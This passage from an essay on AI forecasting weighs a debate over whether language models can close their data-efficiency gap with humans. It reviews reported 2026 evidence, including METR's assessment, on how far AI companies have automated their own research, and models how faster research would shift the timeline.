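Even with enough data, automated researchers might be good at the wrong kind of research. AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski gave about an even chance that by 2029 there would be general AI that keeps improving itself. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4 percent chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030.

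Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that language models needed far more data than people and did badly on truly new problems. Demski doubted that these weaknesses were fundamental. He pointed out that larger models learn more from each example. He had also changed his mind after reading that BabyLM entries matched GPT-2 after training on about as many words as a person hears. Benson-Tilsen replied that matching GPT-2 meant doing much worse than people. Later BabyLM results mostly support Benson-Tilsen, because the entries still do worse than people on tasks that need understanding. Model size alone isn't enough to support Demski's argument either, because under the Chinchilla law it saves too little data.

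But Demski had another argument that doesn't require language models to overcome their weaknesses first. He compared AI research to whack-a-mole because researchers fix one shortcoming after another and can try again when a fix fails. If models became good enough at programming and running experiments, they could "take the mallet" and find the remaining fixes faster. People would also have more time to think about new approaches.

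Benson-Tilsen answered that a mind needs several deep algorithmic ideas, and that ten times as much spare time doesn't produce ten times as many such ideas. He said most scientists never have one, and the few who do usually have it after a long struggle with a problem. Like Byrnes, he also doubted that models could pick up the skill from published work, which leaves out the false starts. He accepted that AI would speed up the relevant research, but doubted the speedup would be much more than a factor of two. He thought the companies weren't working on the right problem, so going faster wouldn't help them much.

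Their disagreement is about whether data efficiency is one deep idea or many ordinary improvements. Ordinary improvements have already greatly reduced the data that small language models need, which favours Demski. But they haven't given the models a person's ability to learn unfamiliar things, which is what Benson-Tilsen meant. Demski's confidence also wasn't very stable. He said his median estimate for superintelligence was usually decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen, and a few years away after talking with Kokotajlo.

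### How far AI companies have automated their research

The evidence has grown since then, though most of it comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but the estimate relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

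In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave more detail. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that between March and October the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

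*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents had success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 29 percent for building environments in which to train and test models. The 29 percent figure matters here because Forethought expects automated researchers to build such environments when they run out of human data.

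OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. According to Infobae, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. The pretraining researchers' answers are slight evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view, and much of the progress on data efficiency would have to happen in pretraining. But discovering a new way to learn is much harder than making a useful suggestion in conversation.

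The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its main result is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

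Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document was less certain, with a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between the company's claim and METR's is therefore small compared with the uncertainty in both. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the result properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

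OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's capability index, only 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for frontier models since late 2024. From May to October, the working time of OpenAI's agents rose elevenfold per researcher. Some of the benefit may take time to appear, but these figures give no reason to expect eleven times as much agent labour to bring close to eleven times as much progress.

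A feedback loop also requires each improvement to make the next one come faster. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that systems can sometimes improve how they improve themselves in limited settings, but that studies haven't yet established reliable acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that METR thinks the pace could increase further. The *Technical primer* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

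None of these measurements tracks data efficiency. A company can raise its benchmark scores by training on more or better examples, even if its models are no better at learning from each one. Forethought and Reed both suspect that better data accounts for much of what people usually call algorithmic progress. So METR's result doesn't show that Anthropic is closing the gap in data efficiency twice as fast as before, or at all.

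### What faster research would do to the date

An example with invented rates shows how much depends on this. Suppose machines need 10,000 times as much data as people, the upper end of the range that remained after Patel's allowance for the senses. If researchers reduce the gap threefold every year, closing it takes

ln 10,000 / ln 3 ≈ 8.4 years

This research would take 1.7 years if AI made it five times faster from the start. Closing the gap in one year, as happens in the *AI 2027* scenario, would require research to run more than eight times faster.

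The date also depends on when the speed-up begins. In this example, each year of delay before the fivefold speed-up adds 0.8 years to the total. If the speed-up begins after three years, the gap closes after about 4.1 years, and more than 70 percent of that time passes before the speed-up starts. A forecaster would then learn more from studying when AI will automate research than from estimating how quickly automated researchers could solve the problem.

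The table also includes two less convenient possibilities. In the first, each threefold reduction takes 20 percent more work than the one before. In the second, a single compact idea would reduce the gap a thousandfold, and ordinary research would close the remaining factor of ten. As in the earlier calculation, people working without AI would have a 5 percent chance of finding the idea each year, and faster research would raise that chance in proportion.

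| How the gap closes | No speed-up | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold every year | 8.4 years | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Each threefold step takes 20% more work | 18 years | 9 years | 3.6 years |
| One idea closes most of it (median) | 13.5 years | 6.8 years | 2.7 years |

The outcomes behind the median in the last row vary widely. Whatever the speed of research, there is a 35 percent chance that the single idea closes the gap sooner than the steady threefold reductions would have. But even when research runs five times faster, there is a 10 percent chance that nobody has found the idea after nine years. Progress would also be hard to predict. At five times the speed, ordinary research would reduce the gap from 10,000-fold to 1,000-fold in about five months, then seem to stall until someone found the idea.

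The speed-up in the last row is also the most doubtful, because AI might make experiments much faster without making deep ideas more frequent. If Benson-Tilsen is right that the relevant research can't go much more than twice as fast, the median stays near seven years even if companies do everything else five times faster. If AI doesn't help find the idea at all, the median is still 13.5 years. In Byrnes's scenario, the idea might come from a small group outside the big companies, and that group would have fewer AI agents to help it.

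There doesn't appear to be any survey of experts on when machines will match people's overall data efficiency. The closest thing to a forecast comes from one *AI 2027* author, who said that the scenario's imagined systems get there by the end of 2027, but this is part of a story and has no probability attached. The scenario itself gives a figure only for computation, describing an agent that is still about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain after the gap has narrowed. Its writers had planned to discuss data efficiency in that passage but couldn't decide how to define it.
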